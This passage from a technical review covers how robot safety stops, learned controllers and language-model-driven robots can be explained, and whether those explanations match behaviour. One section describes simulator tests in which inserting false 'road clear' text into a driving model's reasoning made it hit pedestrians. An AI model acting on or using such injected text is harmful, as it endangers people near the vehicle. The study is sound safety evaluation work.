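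That last condition matters when several rules are active. Suppose a worker is too close and visibility is also poor. If distance has priority, the answer to "why did you stop?" may mention only the distance. The worker then steps back, but the robot doesn't move because visibility is still poor. "What if I step back?" is a more useful question for getting the robot moving, because evaluating every rule again to answer it would reveal the problem in advance.

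Questions can never change the limits in $P$, so a worker in a hurry can't use them to make the robot accept a visibility of 0.5. This also makes the dialogue less useful to an inspector who suspects that the 0.60 limit is wrong, because the software treats that limit as given.

The paper's longest example shows how easily a conversation can go beyond the rules. The robot has paused because a forklift blocks its view. A worker offers to guide it past by hand, and the robot agrees if the worker stays within one metre of its right side. Elsewhere, the paper gives 1.5 metres as an example of the minimum distance. If that limit applied here, the guide would trigger a stop. The robot would need a separate limit for guided movement, or a priority order that puts guidance above distance, and the paper specifies neither. The paper presents a rule-based simulation with no model of uncertainty. It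 includes no user study, so nobody has yet tested whether the robot's answers help a crew.

### Where the limit comes from and when the stop ends

An explanation such as "worker within three metres" leads to the question of why three. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) uses a formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people, to calculate the distance ten times a second:

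$$S = v_r t_r + b + v_h(t_r + t_s) + C + z_r + z_s$$

The person moves at speed $v_h$ and the robot at $v_r$. The robot needs time $t_r$ to react and $t_s$ to stop, and travels a distance $b$ while braking. $C$ is an extra margin, and $z_r$ and $z_s$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

Suppose the beam robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react, and then brakes for two seconds over two metres. A worker walks towards it at 1 metre per second, the margin is one metre, and the robot's and worker's positions could each be wrong by 5 centimetres. The required distance is 0.6 + 2 + 2.3 + 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 6 metres. If the robot travels at half the speed, the distance falls to 3.2 metres. After a stop, a display could show these terms, so a foreman could see that driving more slowly would reduce the number of stops. An inspector could also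 check the assumed walking speed, which neither a decision tree nor the bare rule would show. On the manufacturing robot, this variable distance added 11% to total production time compared with running without safety stops.

The cause of a stop may also be gone by the time anyone asks. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that stops when somebody interrupts a light curtain. The stop lasts until a person has cleared the area and acknowledged the stop on a control panel. If the beam robot worked like this, the foreman might arrive to find nobody near it and no distance rule active. The log therefore has to record both the original trigger and that the robot is waiting for a reset. The correct answer to "what if I step back?" would be that the robot stays stopped until somebody resets it at the panel.

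That humanoid also has a laser-based obstacle stop, which its designers deliberately leave out of the certified safety case. The two stops may look identical to an observer, so an explanation should identify which system acted.

### What each explanation is faithful to

Rieder and colleagues require their trees to classify every state in the model correctly, so the trees match the shield exactly on each state's class and the actions allowed there.

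But a correct tree can still give a poor reason, because the program that builds it chooses questions that separate the classes well, whether or not they concern the cause of the danger. Suppose all the trenches on a site are at its eastern end. A tree might then classify every state in the model correctly by checking whether the robot is more than 60 metres east of the gate. A crew would learn nothing about trenches from this, and if somebody dug one in the west, the crew wouldn't know that the old answer no longer applied. The execution tree is better in this respect because it shows the robot ending up in the trench.

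If the log is complete, Xu and colleagues' explanations are faithful to the rule that the safety controller applied, because the dialogue uses the same rules and values as the controller. They don't show what would have happened without the rule, so a crew that hears "visibility 0.52, required 0.60" knows which condition failed but not whether an accident was likely. The two methods could complement each other, with the log identifying the trigger and an execution tree showing what the rule prevented, but neither paper combines them.

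Being able to question a robot may also make people agree with it too often. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), conversational explanations raised operators' rate of agreement with a system from 0.74 to 0.89, without a matching rise in appropriate reliance.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The three-lane motorway shield had a risk limit of zero, but a few crashes still occurred while a car was learning to drive with it. Rieder and colleagues attribute them to small inaccuracies in the model. Since the trees come from the same model, they would have contained the same errors as the shield about the states before those crashes. An investigator could not find the cause of an accident from the trees alone and would have to compare the model's predictions with what the car did.

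Faulty sensing affects Xu and colleagues' log in much the same way. If dust makes the scanner register a worker 1.2 metres away, the robot stops and truthfully explains that the measured distance was below the limit. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an analysis of what could go wrong with a medical robot, lists momentary sensor glitches and overly strict thresholds among the causes of unnecessary stops. It recommends that the robot stop for a fault only if it persists over several measurements. Including those measurements in the explanation could also help people spot a faulty sensor. For example, a distance of 1.2 metres in one measurement and 6 metres in the next would give a foreman reason to check the scanner.

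A safety display can also report correctly what the filter is doing when the filter's map of the surroundings is wrong. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator steers a robot's tool towards one switch while a filter keeps it away from another. The operator's headset shows whether the filter has paused the motion, is passing commands through or is changing them. The tests included an old map that no longer matched the position of the switch panel. The headset can correctly show that the filter is changing a command even when the map is out of date, so the operator also needs to know how old the map is.

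Engineers can instead design the shield to account for uncertainty about the robot's true state, which ordinary shields treat as known. In Scarbro and colleagues' design, the robot's vision system outputs a set of possible states, and the shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in all of them. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses probabilities and takes into account the robot's earlier observations.

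The figures from their worked example also fit the beam robot. Suppose driving on is acceptable only if the path is clear, and the robot puts the probability of that somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Its camera now reports "clear". The camera gives this report with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 if the path is clear, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if it is not. Under the least favourable values, the probability that the path is clear becomes

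$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$$

Under the most favourable values, it is 0.87. If the shield requires at least 0.6 in the worst case, the robot stops, even though its camera has just reported a clear path. A faithful explanation would be that the robot can't be sure enough that the path is clear, so the crew would know to clean the lens or improve the lighting. "Obstacle ahead" would be false and would lead them to look for an obstacle instead.

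This kind of caution produces many more stops to explain. Scarbro and Mangal simulated an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway for 20 steps. With their most rigorous shield, the aircraft strayed too far in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in another 21.5% because the shield blocked every action. With a shield that used only the latest camera image, it strayed too far in only 8.5% of runs but got stuck in 91.5%. The formal guarantee is also weak over many steps. Even at the strictest setting they tested, the probability that the aircraft stays safe for all 20 steps is only guaranteed to be at least 0.36, and only if the camera's estimated error rates are right.

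Any answer about what would happen next also goes out of date. If the robot tells a worker that it could move once the forklift has gone, and another person then walks up, the answer is no longer true. Gao and colleagues describe systems that give each batch of planned movements an expiry time, after which the robot must check the batch again before acting on it. On a busy site, "what if" answers need to expire and be rechecked in the same way.

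### Why the robot was going that way

Both methods explain why the robot may not take an action, but not why its controller proposed it. When the shield allows several actions, the learned controller picks one, and Rieder and colleagues' method doesn't explain that choice. Xu and colleagues' log records the action the robot took, but not why the task controller proposed what it did. If the bricklayers ask why the beam robot keeps driving past them and then halting, the methods can fully explain every halt but not why the robot takes that route.

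A robot's route can be explained if its planner compares options in terms that people understand. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) work with a ship's collision avoidance system that chooses the course with the lowest sum of seven costs, such as the risk of collision, breaches of the rules of navigation and deviation from the planned speed. To explain why the system chose one course over another, their software finds the cost on which the chosen course has the largest advantage and expresses it as something a sailor would recognise, for example the closest distance to another vessel.

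Suppose the beam robot's planner scored the route past the bricklayers at 2 for collision risk and 5 for length, and a route round the back at 1 and 9. The totals are 7 and 10, so the robot takes the first route. The software reports only an advantage of the chosen option, so its explanation is that the route is shorter. This is faithful to the calculation but omits the route's higher collision risk, which is what the bricklayers would care about.

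Four experienced ship's officers tried the system in simulated encounters, two with one other vessel and two with several. Their responses suggest that the comparisons helped them understand the system's aims, especially when several vessels were involved, but could also add to their workload. Jose and colleagues suggest giving such explanations on demand or only in certain situations. With four participants, the study can show only that the idea deserves a larger test. The method works only for planners with separate, meaningful costs.

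In *xSRL*, Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025) try to explain both the task and safety choices of learned controllers. They train two additional networks, one to estimate each action's future reward and the other its risk. When the estimated risk is too high, a separate safety policy takes over. The software draws a graph of the robot's typical behaviour and labels each action as a "task decision" or a "safety decision".

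In a study, 270 participants answered questions about robots, including what the robot would do in a risky state and why. For protected robots, people who saw the full graph answered 77.4% of questions correctly, compared with 73.7% for those who saw a graph without the estimates and labels and 68.9% for those who saw only the estimates. For robots under attack with no protection, people who saw either kind of graph answered 60.4% correctly.

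However, people's answers can only be as good as the graph, and in this case its estimates come with no proof. The graph correctly predicted between 31.7% and 63.4% of actions, depending on the robot. For the two robots with a separate safety policy, it correctly identified which policy was in control 59.2% and 94.7% of the time. The task policy chose most of the actions for the robot with the higher figure, so a graph that labelled everything a "task decision" would also have scored well.

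## Can an explanation of a learned controller itself be proved correct?

If a robot's controller is a small neural network, a computer can prove that certain inputs were enough to force the robot's action. Explanations of shields don't cover the learned controller's own choices, and the graphs by Shefin and colleagues give only estimates about those choices.

Most tools for explaining a network score each input feature by its importance. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, assume that the network behaves almost linearly near the input being explained, so that each feature adds a fixed amount to the result whatever the others are. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these with Anchors and SIS, which look for a set of features that is enough to determine the network's answer. Anchors and SIS both rely on sampling, so they can miss a case where the answer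 changes. In tests, the sets that Anchors returned were truly sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 3% of small photographs and 17% of traffic signs. The figures for SIS were 22%, 0% and 6%.

### Inputs that force an action

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, replace the score with a property that is either true or false. Let $v$ be the input the network received, made up of features $v_i$ such as single laser readings, and let $a$ be the action that the network $N$ chose. An abductive explanation is a set of features $E$ for which

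$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \in E} x_i = v_i\Big) \Rightarrow N(x) = a$$

As long as the features in $E$ keep their values, the network chooses the same action whatever the values of the other features. The set of all features always meets this condition but is uninformative, so smaller sets are better. An explanation is minimal if removing any single feature would violate the condition, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

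A contrastive example is a set of features $C$ that could change the action if they alone changed:

$$\exists x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin C} x_i = v_i\Big) \land N(x) \neq a$$

The paper illustrates these definitions with a toy network with three binary inputs and two possible actions. For the input (1, 1, 1), the hidden neurons take the values 7, 8 and 11 and the two outputs are 15 and −4, so the network chooses the first action. It also chooses the first action for (1, 1, 0) and whenever the third input is 1. It chooses the second action for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

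These inputs have no meaning in the paper, but a beam robot could follow the same pattern. Suppose the inputs are "loaded", "wet ground" and "worker near", and the first action is to slow down. The robot then slows down if a worker is near, or if it is carrying a beam on wet ground. When all three facts hold, {worker near} is the minimum explanation. The set {loaded, wet ground} is also minimal, because neither fact is enough alone. Changing any one fact would not change the action, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would conclude that none mattered. The minimal contrastive examples are {wet ground, worker near} and {loaded, worker near}.

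Every explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive example. If they had none in common, an engineer could hold the whole explanation fixed while changing the contrastive features. The action would then have to stay the same and also be able to change, which is impossible. A set that shares a feature with every set in a collection is called a hitting set, and the minimal explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of all the contrastive examples. In the toy case, {worker near} and {loaded, wet ground} each hit both contrastive examples. Likewise, the minimal contrastive examples are the minimal hitting sets of the explanations. These relationships are useful in practice because small changes often alter a network's decision, which makes small contrastive examples easy to find.

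### How a program checks a candidate

A verification query consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. A verifier program searches for an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second. A query that tests a candidate explanation has an input condition that fixes the chosen features at their values and an output condition that requires a different action. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, the candidate is an explanation.

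A program could try all eight possible inputs to the toy network, but laser readings vary continuously, so a verifier has to reason about ranges instead. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* gives a small example with input (0, 1, 1) and outputs 15 and 46, so the second action wins. Suppose the second and third features stay at 1 while the first takes any value from 0 to 1. One hidden neuron adds twice the first feature, twice the second and once the third, so its value lies between 3 and 5. When the verifier carries such ranges through the whole network, the first output lies between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. These ranges don't overlap, so the second action always wins.

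Finding a minimal explanation takes many such queries. The simplest method tries to drop features one at a time, like the search for a minimal core, and its result can likewise depend on the order in which it tries them. In the worst case, the time each query takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### When each action changes the next input

A robot's controller chooses again and again, and each action affects what the sensors register next. Bassan and colleagues therefore define explanations for a run of $k$ steps. The explanation is a list of feature sets $E_1, \dots, E_k$, one for each step, and it must force the whole sequence of actions. Let $s_t^i$ be the value of feature $i$ at step $t$ of the actual run, and let $T$ be the rule that says which inputs can follow which. The condition, for all possible inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$, is

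$$\Big(\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k-1} T(x_t, N(x_t), x_{t+1}) \land \bigwedge_{t=1}^{k} \bigwedge_{i \in E_t} x_t^i = s_t^i\Big) \Rightarrow \bigwedge_{t=1}^{k} N(x_t) = a_t$$

Suppose the beam robot slows down at two steps in a row and, under the rule $T$, a worker who is near at the first step is still near at the second. Then "worker near" at the first step explains both actions, and the explanation needs no features from the second step.

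The most direct way to find such an explanation is to unroll the network by joining $k$ copies of it into one large network and treating the run as a single decision. The explanations are usually small, but each query then involves a network $k$ times as large.

Explaining each step separately and combining the results is much faster. The combined explanation is always correct, because the features at each step force that step's action. It can be needlessly long, because it ignores what carries over from one step to the next. For the beam robot, it would list "worker near" twice.

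Incremental search takes the carry-over into account without copying the network. It begins with every feature at every step held fixed, removes what it can from the first step, and then moves on to the second. While it works on a step, the features it has kept force all the earlier actions, and every feature at later steps is still fixed. It therefore only has to check whether the current action can change, which takes one copy of the network and the rules that link the steps.

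The remaining method, reverse enumeration, uses hitting sets. The program looks for contrastive examples at each step separately, then works backwards to check whether the earlier steps allow them. Some changes are possible only if earlier inputs change too. For the worker to be absent at the second step, for instance, the worker must also be absent at the first. The program discards changes that could never arise. A solver then finds the smallest set of features that includes at least one from each remaining contrastive example.

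### Results for two small robots

Bassan and colleagues tried the methods on two learned controllers. The first moves a simulated robot across a 10-by-10 grid called GridWorld. Its network has eight inputs (the robot's position, the target's position and four obstacle sensors) and two hidden layers of eight neurons each. The second controls TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot. Its network has nine inputs (seven laser distances, plus the angle and distance to the target) and two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Runs had up to 14 steps in GridWorld and up to eight for TurtleBot, with a time limit of three hours per step.

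| Aim | Method | GridWorld: seconds | GridWorld: features | GridWorld: solved | TurtleBot: seconds | TurtleBot: features | TurtleBot: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Unrolling | 304 | 33 | 98% | 1,084 | 6 | 91.2% |
| Minimal | Each step alone | 1 | 34 | 99.9% | 1 | 24 | 100% |
| Minimal | Incremental | 1 | 18 | 99.7% | 764 | 6 | 97.1% |
| Minimum | Unrolling | 405 | 14 | 29.8% | 2,228 | 6 | 27.1% |
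| Minimum | Each step alone | 4 | 35 | 98.3% | 77 | 17 | 100% |
| Minimum | Incremental | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% | 637 | 6 | 28.8% |
| Minimum | Reverse | 39 | 7 | 99.7% | 267 | 5 | 96.8% |

Times and sizes are averages over the runs that each method solved, so rows with low success rates are not directly comparable with the others. Unrolling and reverse enumeration should agree on the minimum size for any given run, which makes the GridWorld averages of 14 and 7 hard to reconcile. The broad pattern is still clear. Explaining each step separately is fast, but the explanations are three to five times longer than those from reverse enumeration and may not be minimal for the run as a whole. Reverse enumeration is the only method that reliably finds minimum explanations. It takes four and a half minutes on average for TurtleBot, which is acceptable for an investigator but too slow for a foreman waiting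 beside a halted robot.

Some of the explanations are very short. In one GridWorld run, the network received 64 feature values over eight steps, and five of them were enough to determine the entire path. These were part of the robot's location at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth.

The TurtleBot results cover only runs in which every step, except perhaps the last, was a turn on the spot. Bassan and colleagues restricted the runs this way because the rule $T$ is easy to write for turns. The robot's lasers are 30 degrees apart and it turns by 30 degrees at a time, so after a turn each reading moves to the neighbouring laser and only one reading is new. If the robot drives forward, nobody can predict the next readings exactly without a map.

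They also took the top-scoring features from LIME and SHAP, as many as the minimum explanation contained, and checked whether those features were sufficient. For single steps, LIME succeeded in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP in 2% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither exceeded 2.1%, and for seven or more both scored zero. The test is strict, because one wrong feature at the minimum size is enough to fail, and neither tool was designed to find sufficient sets. Still, the results show that an operator should not assume that the top-scoring features determined the robot's action.

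### Replacing the network with a tree

Engineers can also avoid explaining the network by training a simpler controller to replace it. VIPER, a method from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), turns a trained network into a decision tree. Unlike the trees that summarise a shield, this tree chooses the robot's actions.

The program first records what the network does in the states it visits and trains a tree to copy those actions. It then puts the tree in control, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the examples collected so far. After many rounds it keeps the tree that performs best.

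Not every copying error matters equally. In an empty yard, a wrong turn costs the beam robot a few seconds, but beside a worker it could injure someone. VIPER therefore weights each state $s$ by

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if the robot takes action $a$ once and the network then resumes. If the yard has values of 100 and 99, its weight is 1. If the state beside the worker has values of 100 and −100, its weight is 200, so it appears 200 times as often in the training data. On the video game Pong, this produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

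Trees are much easier to verify than networks. For a simplified Pong, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent's paddle, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. To prove that it never loses, Bastani and colleagues only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps. The solver found a counterexample in which the paddle swings back and forth and misses a ball that started near the edge of the screen. Either adding one node to the tree or slightly lengthening the paddle fixed the problem, and the solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired controller never loses.

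That counterexample did not occur with the original network, so copying the network into a tree introduced the failure. The network might have had other faults that nobody could find, and a verified tree may well be the safer choice. If the tree drives the robot, the path through it faithfully explains each action. But if an engineer keeps the network in control and shows people the tree as its explanation, the tree describes a different controller.

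Copying can also reduce performance. For a simulated running robot called half-cheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that although anyone can list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, people can't work through a deep tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance between size and performance, so they may be larger than necessary.

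The method also needs meaningful inputs. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the screen's pixels. A beam robot's tree could test the distance to the nearest worker, but another component, probably a neural network, would have to find the worker in the camera image. The proof about the tree would not cover that component.

### How large a network is within reach

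*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) observes that the complexity that makes learned controllers capable also makes it hard to be confident in them. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) likewise reports that guarantees become harder to provide as controllers grow. Recent work on scaling up formal explanations has mostly used image classifiers, which make one decision at a time.

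Shrinking the network can save time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges hidden neurons that behave alike and widens the ranges to allow for the error, so that any explanation proved for the small network also holds for the original. In its example, fixing only the third feature gives the merged network output ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These overlap, so they don't settle whether the explanation holds. The program then splits one of the neurons off again, which narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the proof succeeds. Across three sets of images, this method cut running time by 36% to 56%.

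*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by discarding many features at once. Discarding features just because each is irrelevant alone is risky, since two of them can be decisive together, like the wet ground and the nearby worker in the toy case. The program therefore adds up the most that a group of features could contribute and discards the group only if the total can't change the answer. For one traffic sign network, it took 7.4 seconds per image instead of 185 and left 322 features instead of 338. The trade-off is that an explanation may still contain features that a more exact verifier could remove.

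De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, work with the largest networks, one of which has about 230,000 nonlinear units and 17 million weights. A standard explanation of its answer for a 32-by-32-pixel photograph took more than seven hours and kept about 730 pixels. The verifier kept all of them because it ran out of time, not because it had shown that any of them mattered. De Palma and colleagues therefore label undecided pixels as unknown, let them vary and carry on. This took 1.8 hours and kept about as many pixels, but for 467 of them the program found a change that would alter the answer. These figures are averages over only three images.

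These faster methods also let the free pixels change only slightly, by about 6% of the brightness range for those photographs and 1% for Boumazouza and colleagues' traffic signs. Under the 2023 definition, a feature outside the explanation may take any value. If an explanation of the beam robot's action omits the left side of the camera image, the faster methods' proof covers a slight change in the light there but not a worker walking in from the left, who would change those pixels far more.

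Formal explanations of a whole sequence of actions have so far been computed for robot controllers with up to 64 hidden neurons, over a few turns. Explanations of single decisions have been computed for networks thousands of times larger, but they hold only for small changes to the input and take hours to compute. All these networks are far smaller than the ones with billions of weights that drive language-model robots. The explanations can also become too long to use. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a richer kind of logical formula that can take up hundreds of megabytes for a single decision.

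### True of the network, but useful to whom?

Suppose a display shows the foreman that two laser readings and the angle to the target forced the robot to turn left. The statement may be proved correct, but it doesn't mention a goal, a rule or an obstacle, so the foreman can't tell whether the robot was avoiding a skip or had learned a habit. The papers on formal explanations judge them by size and computing time, but a short list of numbers may still be unclear.

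An explanation can also mislead by leaving out another that is equally true. When the beam robot slows down, "worker near" is a correct and minimum explanation. If the worker then leaves, the robot stays slow because it is loaded and the ground is wet. The contrastive example {wet ground, worker near} would be more useful here. From it, the crew would learn that changing both facts together could restore full speed, but not what values they would need. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes these values for simulated worlds with discrete states by searching for the smallest changes to the state that alter the action. It also maps the connected region of states around the current one in which the action stays the same.

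An explanation may list some features only because of situations that can't occur. The definition lets free features take any combination of values within their limits, including laser readings that no real room could produce. If one impossible combination would change the action, the explanation has to include an extra reading to exclude it. Rules such as $T$ remove some of these combinations, but someone has to write those rules.

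A proved explanation also doesn't show that the action was safe. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 controllers for a TurtleBot, each with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and a success rate of at least 96% in training. Using verification queries, they found that 752 of the controllers would, in some cases, drive the robot forward into an obstacle it could have turned away from. Only two controllers passed all the tests, which also checked for endless turning on the spot. Trials on a physical robot confirmed that the rejected controllers were flawed. Each of those decisions to drive forward would still have a valid abductive explanation, because the definition requires only that the inputs force the action.

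An engineer can still learn something about safety from what an explanation omits. If a proved explanation for "drive forward" omits the front laser reading, the robot would have driven forward whatever that laser detected, including a worker directly ahead, as long as the listed readings stayed the same. This holds only under the strict definition, in which features outside the explanation may take any value. An inspector who already suspects the problem can skip the explanation and query the network about collisions directly. Such queries usually took seconds in Amir and colleagues' tests.

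## Do the explanations of robots run by language models match what they do?

Some robots run by language models act on the explanations they write, while others write explanations that barely affect how they move. The two kinds of explanation can sound equally convincing. Researchers have to tell them apart by experiment, because the networks have billions of weights, far too many for the proofs that work on small controllers.

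### From camera images to motion

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs movements. Engineers usually start with a model already trained on a large collection of images and text, then train it further on recordings of people operating robots or driving cars.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studies DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion weights that controls a simulated robot arm. Part of the network converts each image into tokens, the numerical units in which language models also process words. A language model reads these tokens along with an instruction such as "turn on the stove", then writes a short passage that names the objects in the scene and the next movement. It uses the images, the instruction and this passage to produce ten actions at once. Each action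 consists of seven numbers, of which three move the gripper, three rotate it and one opens or closes it. After those ten actions, the model receives new images and writes a new passage. Driving models work in much the same way but output a path for the next few seconds.

Let $o$ be what the model observes, including the instruction, $z$ the text it writes and $a$ its action. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe such a model with the equation

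$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o)$$

The model first generates a text from the observation $o$, then chooses an action given both the observation and the text. Because the action also depends directly on $o$, the network can predict it from the images without using the text. Foutter and colleagues therefore distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose the action.

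A network is unlikely to learn to use its written reasoning if easier inputs are enough for the task. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several driving models on about 50,000 scenes. One that received camera images and wrote out its reasoning scored 92.6 on a test of its plans for the next three seconds. Another scored 92.9 without images or written reasoning, using only the car's current motion, recent path and navigation goal. These were evidently enough to predict most of what a human driver would do. Without that information, the reasoning model's score fell to 54.6.

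### Reasoning text, narrators and monitors

When a robot run by a language model explains its behaviour, the explanation can come from something other than the model that controls its movements. Reasoning text comes from the controlling model itself, which generates it before acting, so the text may be part of what causes the action.

A narrator is a separate language model that reads the robot's log afterwards and turns it into sentences. It had no part in the action, so its account can be no better than the log. If the beam robot's log records that the safety filter braked because the distance was too short, the narrator can report the real cause. If the log contains only images, positions and motor commands, the narrator has to guess why the network turned left, and the guess may sound just as confident. Gao and colleagues use the hypothetical case of a gripper that closes without securing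 a cup. The log records the miss, but the cause could be an outdated estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grip or a late movement. An engineer would need evidence from each component to tell which it was. An engineer can test a narrator by changing the recorded cause in a copy of the log and checking whether the narration changes too. If it does, the narrator follows the log, but the log may still be incomplete.

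A vision-language monitor checks the camera images and reports when the robot violates a constraint, such as "nobody stands under the beam". If this report stops the robot, it correctly identifies the cause of the stop, even when the monitor has misclassified a hanging jacket as a worker. But it doesn't explain why the controller was steering towards the jacket. And if the software prompts the monitor for a verdict first and a reason afterwards, that reason needs testing like any other generated explanation.

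Few studies so far seem to have directly tested whether robots' explanations match what they do. The main ones from 2025 and 2026 examine reasoning text, mostly from driving models, and all use simulators or recorded scenes.

### Does the motion follow the text?

To find out whether a robot acts on its reasoning, researchers keep the images the same, replace the text and see whether the action changes. They also need a control, because a network may react to any change of wording. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measure the effect of an edit $T$ as

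$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a) - D(a_P, a)$$

Here $a$ is the path the model plans from its own text, $a_T$ is the path after the edit, $a_P$ is the path after a paraphrase, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the change of meaning accounts for the other 0.5 metres.

For comparison, they also blanked the cameras, which moved the paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average. The table gives the effect of each edit as a percentage of that shift. AutoVLA appears twice because they tested it on two sets of scenes.

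| Model | Text deleted | Text replaced with filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision taken from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM scenes) | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV scenes) | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text in the usual place, but its meaning has little effect on what they do. Alpamayo-1.5, from the chip maker NVIDIA, shows the opposite pattern. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action generally weak, since even the largest effect of changing a decision is about a fifth of the effect of blinding the model. That comparison may be too demanding, because rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average, which is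 a lot for a car.

These distances don't show whether the car moved in the direction the new text called for. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in a driving simulator. While Alpamayo-1.5 was driving on an empty road, they inserted text about a stopped car ahead, and the distance it planned to cover in two seconds fell by 0.39 metres. Text telling it to accelerate increased that distance by 0.08 metres. When they kept inserting the text about the stopped car for 5.9 seconds, the vehicle ended up 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. As a check, they inserted each model's own text the same way, and this changed nothing.

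ORION also reacted to text, but not to its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues took a passage that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another drive. The passage shortened the planned distance at 82% of steps, by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order did so at 81% of steps, by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original passage. An operator would take that passage as an explanation of the braking, even though meaningless text would have slowed the car just as much.

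A model that acts on its text can also act on false text. Nguyen and colleagues put obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 in a simulator and kept telling it that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and a pedestrian in the centre of the road in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, apparently because the obstacle was too obvious to overrule. Nguyen and colleagues regard these effects as upper bounds, because Alpamayo learned from real roads and probably sees less well in a simulator. The trials still point to a trade-off, since a robot that ignores its text is protected from errors in it but gives explanations of little use.

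### One robot arm, two answers

The two studies of DeepThinkVLA seem to contradict each other. Trinh and colleagues used ten tasks set in the same scene, so only language identifies the task the arm should do. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning text or both, and ran 600 attempts for each combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
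| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | The model's own, based on that instruction | 11.5% |
| Names the wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning text raised success by 47.8 percentage points even though the instruction was still wrong, and it helped on all ten tasks. The text therefore affects what the arm does, but it isn't the only influence, since success remained 38 points below normal. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

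*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no such effect. The arm succeeded in 86% of 100 attempts with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

They also compared the text's statements about gripping with the gripper's movements over the next ten steps. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. The 9.0% may understate how often the arm follows its text, because a stated intention to grasp a bowl can be accurate while the arm is still travelling towards it. This doesn't explain the movements in the opposite direction. When the text said "release", the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

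Both results could be right. If the instruction is correct and the scene makes the task obvious, the arm hardly needs its text. Trinh and colleagues' earlier measurements support this explanation, since wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points in the scene where only language sets the goal, but by 3.2 to 6.2 points in three other groups of tasks. The arm may also use its text to choose which object to handle but not how to handle it. A single faithfulness score would hide this difference, and an operator could reasonably trust the text about the object while doubting the text about the grip.

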